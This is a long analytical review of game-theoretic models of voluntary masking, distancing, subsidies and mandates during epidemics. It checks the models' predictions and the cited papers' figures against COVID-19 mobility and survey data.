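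People who differ in their costs share the burden unequally. Traulsen and colleagues give an example in which two people can reduce their contacts, at a cost of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. With Λ = 1 and α values of 1.0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.01 (for NN, AN, NA and AA), the person with the lower cost cuts contacts and loses 0.7, while the other carries on as usual and loses 0.9. If the second person joined in, they would lose 0.91 and the first would lose 0.51. One person's refusal to give up a hundredth of a unit therefore leaves the other 0.19 worse off. (The paper prints 0.901 and 0.501, which would require α_AA = 0.001.)

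### What constant prevalence leaves out

Traulsen and colleagues hold prevalence constant, which they consider reasonable for a short period. Their game therefore counts the infection a person might pass on in a meeting, but not the infections that follow in later weeks. This omission matters most for masks that protect only the wearer, such as respirators with a valve. In their game, these masks create no conflict between the wearer's interest and everyone's, because the wearer receives the whole benefit. Glaubitz and Fu's masks are of this kind, but they also benefit others, because a wearer who stays healthy this week cannot infect anyone next week.

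Saad-Roy and Traulsen let prevalence respond to behaviour and compare the voluntary outcome with universal adherence. They again find that the voluntary outcome is worse in a middle range, here of transmission rates. With the previous section's values, where the measure halves transmission and infection is ten times as bad as a week of the measure, their formulas give a range of about 2.5 to 7.6 per week. At β = 5, about half the population follows the measure voluntarily and the expected loss is 2.0 per person per week, compared with 1.54 if everyone followed it. Below 2.5 the disease spreads too little for universal adherence to be worthwhile, and above 7.6 everyone adheres voluntarily.

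In these models, universal adherence never lasts without a mandate if it eliminates the disease. Once nobody is infected, the measure is still a burden but has no benefit for the individual, so people drop it and the disease can return.

### Whom the mask protects

In *Games in the Time of COVID-19*, Pejó and Biczók (2021) model a meeting between two people who can each wear no mask, an "out" mask that protects others, or an "in" mask that protects the wearer. The "in" mask is much more expensive than the "out" mask, and infection lowers a player's payoff more than buying either mask does.

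If both people know which of them is infected, the infected person gains nothing from a mask and goes without, so the healthy person buys an "in" mask, which protects its wearer. The cheapest way to prevent the infection is for the infected person to wear an "out" mask, which protects others. If an "in" mask costs 5 dollars and an "out" mask costs 1 dollar, the two people spend 5 dollars where 1 dollar would have been enough. A rule that everyone must wear an "out" mask costs them 2 dollars. The healthy person's mask is useless, but the rule works even when nobody knows who is infected, and it divides the cost equally.

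People who do not know their own status have some reason to wear a mask voluntarily. In the 2020 version of the game, Pejó and Biczók calculate that a mask is worth wearing if

C_use/C_I < ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − p)

where C_use is its cost, ρ is the probability that either person is infected, and p is the probability that the other one wears a mask. The mask helps its wearer only if the wearer is healthy, the other person is infected, and the other person is not wearing one. In their example, Alice puts both probabilities at 50% and an infection would cost her 1,000 dollars in pay, so she would spend up to 125 dollars on a mask. At a more typical ρ of 1%, she would spend up to 5 dollars. In this version one mask protects both people, and Alice is as likely to infect Bob as he is to infect her, so the mask is worth 10 dollars to the two of them together.

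Individual and collective interests conflict less when a mask protects its wearer well. Traulsen and colleagues use laboratory measurements of exhaled particles to ask whether people who already wear surgical masks would switch to tighter FFP2 masks. When everyone else wears a surgical mask, switching lowers a person's own risk by 0.089Λ. If everybody switched, each person's risk would fall by 0.103Λ. There is therefore only a narrow range of costs in which nobody switches although everyone would be better off if all did. For costs between 0.008Λ and 0.089Λ, some people switch and others rely on them.

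In *Prosocial behavior of wearing a mask during an epidemic*, Kabir, Risa and Tanimoto (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a full epidemic model that includes infected people without symptoms. They measure the gap between the average payoff people reach by imitating one another and the best average payoff possible. Improving how well masks protect the wearer closes this gap more effectively than improving how well they protect others. With inexpensive masks, the gap disappears when masks protect the wearer poorly, because wearing them does little good, and also when they protect the wearer very well, because everyone wears one.

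### Three kinds of mask choice

Traulsen and colleagues also let people choose between no mask, a simple mask and a better mask. They take four of the nine α values from the measurements and estimate the other five. When simple masks are cheap enough, everyone wears one. When better masks are cheap relative to simple ones, some people wear a better mask and the rest wear none. Most conflicts in this game are snowdrift games, and they are most severe when better masks are expensive.

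They report that, for some costs, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on the starting point, either everyone wears a simple mask or the population divides between better masks and none. The payoffs printed in the paper do not produce this result. Suppose a simple mask costs 0.1Λ and a better one 0.2Λ. If half the population wears better masks and half wears none, both groups lose 0.211Λ, but someone who puts on a simple mask loses 0.206Λ, so simple masks spread. If everyone wears a simple mask, each person loses 0.204Λ, but someone who goes without loses 0.15Λ, so people stop wearing them. From any mixed start, the population reaches the same state, with 44% wearing no mask, 20% a simple one and 36% a better one.

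The same holds at any pair of costs. With these nine α values, whenever a group of people changes strategies, the new strategies become less attractive relative to the old ones, and games with that property have only one equilibrium. The paper's condition for simple masks to enter a mixture of better masks and no masks also has its inequality reversed, since it is met when better masks are cheap. Other versions of the game can have two stable outcomes. Traulsen and colleagues correctly find them with a single measure when adopting protects a person more if the other person has adopted too.

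In the corrected example, voluntary choice still leads to a higher average loss than necessary. The average loss is 0.212Λ in equilibrium, but it would be lowest, at 0.181Λ, if only 12% of people wore no mask and 61% wore a better mask.

### When people take too much care

In Glaubitz and Fu's game, people make a second mistake that has the opposite effect. They value avoiding an infection today at the full infection cost C_I, even if they are likely to catch the disease next month.

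On the plateau calculated in the previous section, with C_SD = 2 and β_FC = 4, people who adjust at once hold prevalence at 1.9% by wearing masks, and 71% of them eventually catch the disease. With C_I = 10, infections cost 7.1 units per person and masks cost another 3.7 over the whole plateau, for a total of 10.8. If nobody took precautions, 89% would catch the disease and the total would be 8.9. Voluntary protection therefore leaves the population worse off by the model's own costs. Each window of mask-wearing prevents about a tenth of an infection at the time, but about half of those infections happen later anyway.

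Well-timed precautions can do better than either. If nobody takes precautions until only 40% of the population is still susceptible, and all the susceptible people then stay at home for 0.8 units of time, about 68% of the population is eventually infected and the total loss is 7.5. This comparison overstates the benefit of the late response, because 23% of the population would be infected at the same time and C_I does not rise when hospitals are full.

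If people expect a vaccine, the conclusion reverses and voluntary adoption is too low. Suppose everyone still susceptible is vaccinated three units of time after prevalence reaches 0.1%. Voluntary protection then leads to a loss of 4.2, of which 2.2 comes from infections, while doing nothing leads to a loss of 8.9. If people had worn masks from the start and held prevalence at 0.1%, the loss would have been 3.1, nearly all of it from the masks, but nobody in the game wants to wear one at that prevalence. Whether voluntary adoption is too low or too high therefore depends largely on whether an infection avoided now is avoided for good.

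In *Steady-State Social Distancing and Vaccination*, Avery, Chen and McAdams (2024) model an endemic disease and find that people may distance too little or too much, depending on how long immunity lasts. People in the model plan ahead, choose how far to reduce their contacts, and become susceptible again after a fixed period of immunity. The paper proves that people always distance too little if recovery brings no immunity. Distancing becomes excessive when immunity lasts longer than about 600 days, because people discount the benefit of future immunity and so try too hard to avoid infection. In an example where immunity lasts about 1,000 days, people cut their contacts by 13.1%, although a cut of 10.4% would minimise the total burden.

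However, the example assumes that people are very impatient. They discount the future by 5% every ten days, so a loss a year away counts for only 15% of the same loss today. More patient people would give more weight to the immunity that follows an infection.

### Subsidies and mandates

One remedy for an externality is to pay people for the benefit they provide to others. Glaubitz and Fu describe distancing as altruistic and note that governments paid part of the cost of staying at home during COVID-19 through tax cuts and support for workers and employers. In their two-strategy game, a subsidy lowers the cost of distancing, C_SD, and therefore the prevalence at which people start to distance.

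The effect of a subsidy is less predictable when people have more than one way to protect themselves. Avery and colleagues model people who choose between vaccination and distancing, and find that a vaccine subsidy always lowers long-run prevalence but a distancing subsidy can raise it.

A distancing subsidy leads unvaccinated people to cut their contacts more, which reduces new infections at any given prevalence. But it also makes being unvaccinated less unpleasant, so fewer people choose the vaccine. The net effect on prevalence depends on how many people are close to indifferent about vaccination. Prevalence falls if the vaccine's perceived drawbacks vary widely from person to person, because few people change their minds, but it rises if they are similar for nearly everyone, because many people then decide against the vaccine at once.

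In the paper's example, R₀ is 3, immunity lasts 200 days and the distancing subsidy halves the cost of distancing. If vaccine protection also lasts 200 days, the paper's equations give these long-run results.

| Policy | Prevalence | Share vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 1.0% | 37% |
| Vaccine subsidy | 0.5% | 52% |
| Distancing subsidy, vaccine costs vary widely | 0.8% | 29% |
| Distancing subsidy, vaccine costs nearly equal | 1.1% | 12% |

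The paper's text gives the starting prevalence as 2.2%, but that is the figure for a population without a vaccine.

Masks and distancing can also displace each other. In Glaubitz and Fu's game with C_SD = 2, nobody wears a mask that cuts the transmission rate by only 30% if wearing it lowers their payoff by 1, and people hold prevalence at 2.2% by distancing. If a government removes every burden of wearing the mask, including discomfort, everyone wears it and has less reason to distance. Prevalence then rises to 3.2% before enough people distance to stop the rise. Total infections still fall from 72% to 60%, because people keep wearing masks after the plateau, but more people are ill at once, which is worse for hospitals.

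People can respond to a government measure by relaxing their own precautions. McAdams, Song and Zou (2022) find that a policy that modestly reduces transmission has no long-run effect on welfare, unless going out brings social benefits and the epidemic never settles into a steady state.

Mandates instead make it less attractive to go unprotected. Avery and colleagues model a vaccine mandate as a minimum level of distancing for everyone who is not vaccinated. It always reduces prevalence, but it can either raise or lower vaccination, since people feel less need for a vaccine when infections are rarer. They contrast this with France's decision in January 2022 to bar unvaccinated people even from open-air cafés, where the risk of transmission was low. Such a restriction works like a fine, so it raises vaccination and lowers prevalence. A rule that closed only the riskiest and least valued activities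 to the unvaccinated would be gentler, but could leave fewer people vaccinated.

### Layering lighter measures

Dartmouth reports that Fu recommends that officials layer lighter measures and time them to what the public is willing to do. He suggests judging this from surveys, social media and what the local economy can bear. He also advises officials to explain why a measure is necessary and to offer less burdensome options.

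*Social Dilemma of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* calls its approach a "Swiss cheese" model, after the idea that imperfect layers of protection cover one another's holes. But the layers in this model are different people using different measures, so it does not test the advice to layer protections.

Suppose people can wear a mask, which halves the transmission rate, cut their contacts by 40%, or do both. In the running example, an infected person at the start of the epidemic infects 1.25 others on average if everyone wears a mask, 1.5 if everyone cuts contacts, and 0.75 if everyone does both, so only the combination stops the epidemic from growing.

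People would not necessarily choose to combine masks with a cut in contacts. If complete isolation costs 8.5 and the cost rises with the square of the reduction in contacts, as in the model of Schnyder and colleagues, a 40% cut costs 1.36. People put on masks at a prevalence of 2.4%, but adding the cut in contacts is worthwhile only above about 10%. If everyone reacts at once, masks alone keep prevalence below 4%, so nobody combines the two. If complete isolation instead costs 2, people go from a 40% cut to full isolation at about 3% prevalence and never add a mask. In both cases, getting people to combine the two would require a subsidy, a mandate or some concern for others.

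This also limits the advice on timing. Measures that match what people already want meet little resistance, but in the model people adopt them anyway. A well-timed recommendation could still make people react sooner than they would by imitating others, which is slow. It could not make them act at 0.1% prevalence, when masks would do the most good if a vaccine were on its way. The model leaves out mandates and lockdowns, so it cannot show how much resistance an earlier or stricter rule would meet, or whether the benefit would be worth it.

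The shift from distancing to masks described in the previous section also depends on the costs staying the same. On the plateau at 1.9% prevalence, people prefer masks when distancing costs 2. If a subsidy lowered that cost to 1.5, distancing would be better than both a mask and no measure, and people would start returning to it.

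## Testing the model against what people did

The threshold formulas also work in reverse. If people switch measures at a known prevalence, a modeller who knows β and β_FC can calculate what the measure costs them relative to an infection. Suppose that people who took no precautions start to wear masks when prevalence reaches 2%, with β = 10 and β_FC = 5. A mask and no measure have the same payoff at that point, so

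C_FC/C_I = exp(−5 × 0.02) − exp(−10 × 0.02) = 0.905 − 0.819 = 0.086

Wearing a mask for one window is therefore 8.6% as bad as catching the disease. If mask wearers switch to distancing at 3% prevalence, the extra burden of distancing, as a fraction of C_I, equals the infection risk that remains with a mask, 1 − exp(−5 × 0.03) = 13.9%. C_SD/C_I is then 8.6% + 13.9% = 22.5%.

The answer is sensitive to what the modeller assumes. The table shows how the estimate for masks changes with one assumption at a time.

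| Assumption | Prevalence at the switch | C_FC/C_I |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 8.6% |
| Modeller uses reported cases, which are a quarter of all infections | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Disease is more contagious (β = 15, β_FC = 7.5) | 2% | 12.0% |
| Mask removes only a quarter of the transmission rate (β_FC = 7.5) | 2% | 4.2% |

Despite under-reporting, the low threshold estimate of 2.4% still predicts when people will next put on masks, provided that they go by the published figures and testing finds the same share of infections. When testing expands, the threshold will seem to move although nobody's costs have changed.

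People who copy one another also switch late, so prevalence on the day when half of them wear a mask can be far above the threshold. Under the copying rule, however, the ratio of mask wearers to people taking no measure falls while prevalence is below I3 and rises while it is between I3 and I4, whatever ω and κ are. The ratio is therefore lowest when prevalence rises past I3 and highest when it falls back past I3. In the same way, the ratio of distancers to mask wearers changes direction at I2. Researchers could use a weekly survey to estimate the thresholds from these turning points without knowing how fast people copy one another. The estimates would have a small error because unmasked people leave the susceptible group sooner.

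The two dates also provide a check on the model. If the ratio is lowest at 2% prevalence and highest at 1%, the estimates of C_FC/C_I are 8.6% and 4.6%. These should be equal, so something in the model is wrong. The burden of wearing a mask may have fallen, or people may be keeping masks on because others do.

Mandates also make the calculation less reliable. If someone starts staying at home on the day an order begins, when prevalence is 0.1%, we can infer only that their own threshold was above 0.1%.

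Besides these cost ratios, the game makes four predictions that can be checked against observed behaviour. It predicts that people will start to protect themselves once prevalence passes a threshold, give up imperfect protection if prevalence gets high enough, distance before they turn to masks, and not go back to distancing later.

### Whether people respond to prevalence

Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, followed about 20 million American smartphones from January 2020 to January 2021. They used time spent at home and encounters with other phones in shops, bars and restaurants to build a distancing index for each county. They compared counties in the same state on the same day, so statewide orders could not explain the differences. In their regressions, a county with twice as many recent cases as another but the same number of deaths scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher on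 the index, which averaged about 38.

That response is real but modest. The paper's abstract gives a much larger one, with distancing rising 3% for each 1% increase in cases. At that rate, doubling cases would multiply distancing almost eightfold, which is impossible because the index measures percentage reductions and averages 38. The relative sizes are still informative. Without stay-at-home orders or shop closures, people's response to cases was about four-fifths as strong as the overall response, and their response to deaths was about a third as strong.

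Yan, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring voluntary and policy-induced social distancing behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also used phone data from the United States. They found that a stay-at-home order increased time at home about as much as a few dozen additional local cases did. An order therefore partly makes people do sooner what they would have done anyway as cases rose.

In the game, a few dozen cases give most people little reason to distance. In a county of 30,000 people, 30 cases give a reported prevalence of 0.1%. Even if ten times as many people were infected as reported, the risk over a month with β = 10 would be 9.5%, and full distancing would be worthwhile only for someone who thought a month of it less than a tenth as bad as an infection. In March 2020, many people either thought that or reacted to the news from other places.

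Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied daily mobility in Germany's 16 federal states from October 2020 to January 2021. They related it to the number of new infections in the past week and to an index of how strict the rules were, allowing for weekends and weather. Between 1 October and 24 December, average weekly infections rose from 13 to 193 per 100,000 people. In their model, that rise accounts for a fall in mobility of a little over 20%, and stricter rules account for a further 9%.

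The division is less clear than these two numbers suggest. Zozmann and colleagues point out that people also judge how serious the situation is from what their government does, so a new rule can make them more careful in ways it does not require. When they replaced the strictness index with three phases of national policy, the model explained about 70% of the variation in mobility instead of 66%, which may mean that events such as the announcement of a lockdown have an effect of their own. Most earlier studies compared behaviour before and after a stay-at-home order and called the earlier change voluntary, although governments were already issuing advice by then. Their estimates differ widely. One study that Zozmann and colleagues cite found that voluntary changes reduced deaths by 9% and policy by 14%, while another found voluntary changes too small to bring the reproduction number below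 one.

So people do respond to infections without orders, as the game assumes. The online experiment with a virtual disease, where the researchers controlled what participants knew, also supports this. This evidence doesn't show whether people have sharp thresholds. In the German regression, mobility depends on the logarithm of infections, so each doubling of infections lowers mobility by about 6%, whether it starts from 20 per 100,000 or from 100. The researchers chose this smooth shape in advance, and a population of people with sharp thresholds would produce the same curve if the thresholds varied widely, with as many people switching between 0.1% and 0.2% prevalence as between 0.2% and 0.4%. Distinguishing gradual individual responses from sharp thresholds would require records of the same people over several weeks, not just average mobility.

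### Distancing first, masks later

In 2020, pollsters asked representative samples in 14 countries how often they took various precautions, on a five-point scale, and collected 238,797 answers between April and November. After adjustment for the strictness of the rules, people's avoidance of gatherings was 0.68 points lower in the sixth month after their government's first restrictions than in the first month. By the eighth month it had recovered by 0.14 points. Mask-wearing was 0.73 points higher in the sixth month than in the first, and 0.99 points higher in the eighth. Phone data from 124 countries also show people returning to shops and restaurants over the summer and drawing back slightly in the autumn.

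Glaubitz and Fu's simulations also show people distancing before they wear masks. This agreement supports the model less than it seems to, because in several countries masks were scarce at the start of the pandemic, so people who wanted protection had to distance. A fairer test would use places where masks were plentiful and familiar from the beginning.

The autumn of 2020 is harder to explain with the model. In the game, distancing again becomes more common relative to masks whenever prevalence exceeds I2. In Germany, prevalence was higher in the autumn than in the spring, yet Zozmann and colleagues found that mobility fell less. If prevalence in the spring was high enough to make people prefer distancing, it was high enough in the autumn too, unless the costs had changed.

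*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* defines pandemic fatigue as a gradually growing weariness with recommended precautions and a loss of motivation to follow them. In surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany, those with more fatigue reported following the recommendations less. In an online experiment with 1,584 participants, the researchers varied the demotivating side of fatigue and found that it lowered people's intention to follow the recommendations. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but random assignment rules out the possibility that the result came from careless people calling themselves tired. In the game, fatigue corresponds to a higher C_SD.

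Zozmann and colleagues combined 21 survey waves from August 2020 to April 2022 and found that perceived risk also declined over time for the same level of infections. They could not tell whether people had become used to the disease or were right to worry less once they had tests and vaccines, but either would lower C_I.

If people start distancing only at a higher prevalence than before, this shows only that the ratio C_SD/C_I has risen, not which cost changed. Data on mask-wearing can help identify which one. If infection comes to seem half as bad, C_SD/C_I and C_FC/C_I both double, and people should use both measures less. If people only tire of distancing, C_SD/C_I rises and C_FC/C_I stays the same. During 2020, distancing fell and mask-wearing rose, which is better explained by distancing becoming more burdensome, or masks becoming easier to obtain and wear, than by people fearing infection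 less.

In *The impact of behavioral interventions on respiratory viruses in a two-cohort study*, Nikparvar, Exten and Bharti surveyed students and other residents of Centre County, Pennsylvania, about 22 behaviours over the three years after the virus arrived. Both groups took the most precautions, including mask-wearing, in 2020 and then gradually relaxed. Vaccination began in the county in late December 2020, so a lower C_I is the obvious explanation. Students, whose median age was 21, relaxed sooner than the other residents, whose median age was 52.5. That also fits the model, since older people have more to lose from an infection.

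The arrival of the Omicron variant in November 2021 is a small test of whether people resume distancing. The non-students cut down slightly on risky activities, but the students did not. A more contagious variant can also bring distancing back in the game, but the return observed here was minor. People answered questions about the first year in a survey about two years later, and they may have misremembered how careful they were. Nikparvar and colleagues could check these recollections against earlier answers for only six of the 22 behaviours.

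Experience can also make people more careful. In a distancing experiment in China, *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* found that participants from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, were 8.5 percentage points more likely to distance than people from elsewhere. The probability of distancing fell by 7 points for each 1,000 kilometres between a person's home and Wuhan. The researchers suspect that distance from Wuhan reflects how harsh a lockdown people lived through. In Glaubitz and Fu's game, by contrast, two people with the same costs and the same current risk would make the same choice, whatever happened to them in 2020.

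*Essays on Behavioral Epidemic Modeling*, a Virginia Tech dissertation, reports a similar dependence on the past. How strongly people react to a given level of infection varies with the number of deaths so far, vaccination, fatigue and shifting norms. Fitting one set of costs to a whole pandemic will therefore produce an average that may not describe any particular month.

### Sudden jumps in mask-wearing

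Some countries took up masks quickly and others slowly during COVID-19, and the level of infection does not account for the difference. The University of Amsterdam's *Effect of Maskwearing Policies* summarises a study that found the same pattern in many countries, where few people wore masks for a while and then most did within a short time. The researchers built a game in which the benefit of a mask depends on perceived risk, what others do and mandates. In that game, a more contagious disease or a stricter policy can push a country past a tipping point, after which mask-wearing spreads by itself.

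Copying alone can produce a slow start followed by a steep rise in mask wearing, so this pattern does not prove that norms were at work. If the advantage of a mask stays constant, the share of wearers takes about as long to grow from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%, and the total therefore seems to barely change and then jump. In Glaubitz and Fu's game, countries at the same prevalence could also differ in mask wearing if they began with different numbers of wearers.

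Mask-wearing when infections were rare is stronger evidence for norms. On average across the 14 countries, it kept rising through the summer and autumn of 2020. In Germany at the start of October, 13 people per 100,000 tested positive in a week, which is a prevalence of about 0.013% if people are infectious for a week. With β = 10 and a mask that halves transmission, wearing one for a month lowers the wearer's chance of infection by 0.065 percentage points. For someone who would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid the disease, that is worth 65 cents, or 2.60 dollars if testing found only a quarter of infections. Few people can have worn masks for a month for that reason alone.

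Mandates explain part of the rise in mask-wearing, but it rose by more than the strictness of the rules would predict. The remaining explanations are habit, better supply, concern for others and the wish to fit in. The game includes none of these, so its lower threshold for masks describes at best how people start wearing them, not when they stopped in 2020.

### The fall at high prevalence

The COVID-19 evidence above doesn't test the upper threshold, because prevalence never got near it. In Germany, average reported infections reached 193 per 100,000 in a week by late December 2020, or about 0.2% of the population. Even if the true figure was five times as high, about 1%, it was far below the 43.7% at which people in the running example stop wearing a mask that halves transmission.

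A decline in protection while infections are high is easy to mistake for this effect. In Centre County, cases among non-students peaked in autumn 2021, when people were already taking fewer precautions than in 2020. Vaccines became available between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't show how the same people would have reacted to more infections on the same day. The best evidence for any kind of fatalism is still the field experiment in Malawi, which concerned beliefs about HIV, not the prevalence of a respiratory disease.

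An experiment with a simulated disease could test the upper threshold directly. Researchers would randomly assign participants to different levels of prevalence, up to about 50%, and to different lengths of commitment. In the earlier example, β is 0.5 a day, a mask halves it, and a day of mask-wearing is 0.5% as bad as an infection. At 40% prevalence, a participant who has to decide for 30 days should refuse, because wearing a mask for that long is 15% as bad as an infection and lowers the risk by only 4.7 percentage points. A participant who decides one day at a time should accept, because a day of mask-wearing lowers that day's risk by 8.6 points.

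If both groups gave up masks at 40%, saturating risk over the decision window could not be the reason. The daily deciders might be looking ahead and expecting to catch the disease soon anyway, or they might have lost hope. If neither group gave them up, the formula would predict an upper threshold that does not appear in people's behaviour.

### Older people and younger people

The game implies that people who would suffer more from an infection start to protect themselves at a lower prevalence and stop later. *Behavioural response to heterogeneous severity of COVID-19 explains temporal variation of cases* (Steinegger, Arola-Fernández and colleagues, 2022) looked for this pattern in case counts by age. In several countries and regions, older people's share of cases was smallest when infections were rare and grew as infections rose. In every place studied except Catalonia, cases among people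 over 80 also peaked later than cases among younger people, often by a week or more.

Their model has two groups, old people (20% of the population) and young people (80%), who choose whether or not to protect themselves. The risk in the payoffs is proportional to prevalence, so protection is worthwhile above a single threshold prevalence, equal to the cost of the measure divided by the product of its effectiveness and the cost of infection. In the main simulation, protection removes 40% of the risk, and the cost of infection is 500 times that of the measure for young people and 2,000 times for old people. The thresholds are therefore 0.5% for young people and 0.125% for old people.

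When infections are rare, old people still protect themselves and young people do not, so a new wave starts among the young and spreads to the old through contact between the groups. As prevalence rises, young people take precautions too, the groups behave more alike, and old people's share of cases moves closer to their share of the population. The model therefore reproduces both features of the data. Neither appeared when Steinegger and colleagues gave the groups different contact rates but the same cost of infection.

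This result is useful because the pattern depends on the costs in the game. However, the model was compared with the data by eye, not fitted to them. Many parameters produce a delay, and its length depends strongly on how much the two groups mix, which was not measured. A model in which old people are more careful at any prevalence would explain the lower number of cases among them but not the changing share, so the changing share is the feature to test in other epidemics.

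The same model could explain why some second waves were larger than the first. In the model, each wave is smaller than the last if few people protect themselves at the start, but the second can be higher than the first if many do. Steinegger and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Germany and Switzerland may be examples, because people there had watched the epidemic in Italy and Spain before it reached them.

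### Comparison with models that use mobility data

During the pandemic most modellers measured behaviour, or assumed that it followed the rules, instead of trying to predict it. In *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, 48 models included behaviour. Nine used mobility data, 17 used surveys of social contacts and six used both. Most of the other 16 changed transmission on the dates when policies began. Models that do this cannot test a theory of voluntary behaviour, because they assume that people did what the policies intended.

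In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) asked whether measuring behaviour works better than modelling it. They fitted three models to weekly deaths from the first wave in nine places: Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. The models use the same epidemic equations, with ten age groups, but differ in how they include behaviour.

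One model estimates contacts from Google's mobility reports. It squares the remaining mobility because both people in a meeting have to be out, so a 50% drop in mobility leaves a quarter of the contacts. Another adds a group of cautious susceptible people. Other susceptible people join this group faster when more deaths were reported the day before, and members leave it faster when more of the population is living normally. The simplest model has no separate group and lowers everyone's transmission rate as recent and total deaths rise.

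| Measure of performance | Mobility data | Cautious group | Transmission falls with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the model's fit had the smallest average error | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Places where the model was most probable, after a penalty for extra parameters | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Places where the model's forecasts had the best median score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Median forecast error across all places, relative to a naive forecast | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
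| Share of forecasts better than the naive one | 60% | almost 70% | 58% |

A relative error below 1 means that a model did better than the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed number of deaths. On this evidence, the cautious-group model and the mobility model are about equally good, and which is better depends on the measure. The cautious-group model has a small but statistically significant advantage across all forecasts, but the other two models predicted the height and timing of the peak more accurately. Combining the three usually gave better forecasts than any one of them.

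Equal performance is more impressive for the cautious-group model because it used no data on behaviour and estimated people's caution from deaths. Mobility data can also mislead. In Bogotá, emergency measures reduced movement from early 2020 while cases and deaths kept rising, and the mobility model wrongly showed the epidemic shrinking by March or April. The mobility model's average error there was more than twice that of the cautious-group model.

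Another weakness of mobility data is that future mobility is unknown when a forecast is made. Gozzi and colleagues had to assume that mobility would stay at its latest level. In an interview with Northeastern University (2025), Vespignani contrasts epidemics with the weather: "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." A forecast of infections has to allow for how people react to those infections.

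The success of the cautious-group model shows that modellers can treat behaviour as a response to the epidemic, but not that people weigh the drawbacks of protection against the risk of infection, as the game assumes. The model has the same feedback between disease and behaviour as the game, but no payoffs. People in it start to become cautious with the first reported death, so there is no threshold, and they respond to deaths, which lag infections by weeks. The model also does not separate masks from distancing, or voluntary changes from ordered ones.

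Models that fit equally well can also give different estimates of R₀. For Santiago, the estimate was 4.20 from the mobility model and 1.87 and 1.77 from the other two. The choice of model therefore affects the estimated cost ratio C_FC/C_I. With γ = 4, an R₀ of 4.20 means β = 16.8 and an R₀ of 1.87 means β of about 7.5. If people put on masks when prevalence reaches 2%, and masks halve transmission, C_FC/C_I is 13.1% with the higher β and 6.7% with the lower.

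Models that leave out behaviour altogether consistently make deaths fall too fast. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted four models to daily COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One had a constant transmission rate, and in the other three the rate fell as deaths rose, each following a different curve. Each of these three fitted better than the constant-rate model in at least 18 of the 20 places. For the curve that fitted most consistently, the exceptions were Iowa and New York. In most places, deaths rose steeply and then declined more slowly than a constant rate predicts.

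The constant-rate model also underestimated R₀ in every place, by a median of 1.26, and overestimated the share of people who would ever be infected, by a median of 3 percentage points. Both errors arise because the model ignores people becoming more careful. Their caution slows growth early, so fitting the model to the data gives an R₀ that is too low. Since only immunity can end the epidemic in the model, it also predicts too many infections. Pant and colleagues reproduced both errors with artificial data generated from a behavioural model with known values, so noise in the death records cannot be the cause.

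Estimating costs from a switch in behaviour therefore requires a value of β from a model that already includes that behaviour. In the running example, an error of 1.26 in R₀ is roughly the difference between β = 10 and β = 15, which changes C_FC/C_I from 8.6% to 12.0%.

Pant and colleagues selected places with one clear wave of deaths and excluded 31 others, mostly because they had too few deaths or an incomplete wave. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the repeated waves that the game is meant to explain. Their behavioural term also includes the effect of anything that lowered transmission while deaths were high, such as stay-at-home orders.

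### Data that would decide between the explanations

A field test of the game needs measurements that are rarely collected together. Prevalence has to come from testing a random sample, since reported cases change with the number of tests. The same people should report each week whether they wore a mask and how many others they met. They should also report whether they have already had the disease, because the game concerns only those who can still catch it. The survey has to run for at least two waves, so that prevalence passes each threshold in both directions, and it should cover neighbouring areas that introduced mandates on different dates.

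Of the data needed to test the model, contact surveys are the most likely to exist already. Di Domenico, Bosetti and colleagues had both surveyed contacts and contacts estimated from mobility data for France between March 2020 and May 2022 in *Mobility-driven synthetic contact matrices as a scalable solution for real-time pandemic response*. Mobility data don't distinguish masked trips from unmasked ones, so of the two sources, only surveys can track a shift from distancing to masks.

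Such data would separate the main explanations by showing the prevalence at which use of each measure starts to rise or fall. If mask-wearing starts to rise and starts to fall at the same prevalence in every wave, people are responding to risk, and the burden of wearing a mask is constant. If it starts to fall at a lower prevalence than the one at which it started to rise, that suggests norms or habit. Fatigue would raise the threshold for distancing from wave to wave while the threshold for masks stayed the same. Fading fear would raise both.

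A modeller could also add the game to Gozzi and colleagues' comparison. The payoffs and the copying rule would replace the rates at which people join and leave the cautious group. The model would have to forecast the shares of people wearing masks and keeping their distance, as well as deaths. Deaths alone are a weak test, because new infections fall by the same amount whether half of susceptible people keep their distance or all of them wear masks that halve transmission.
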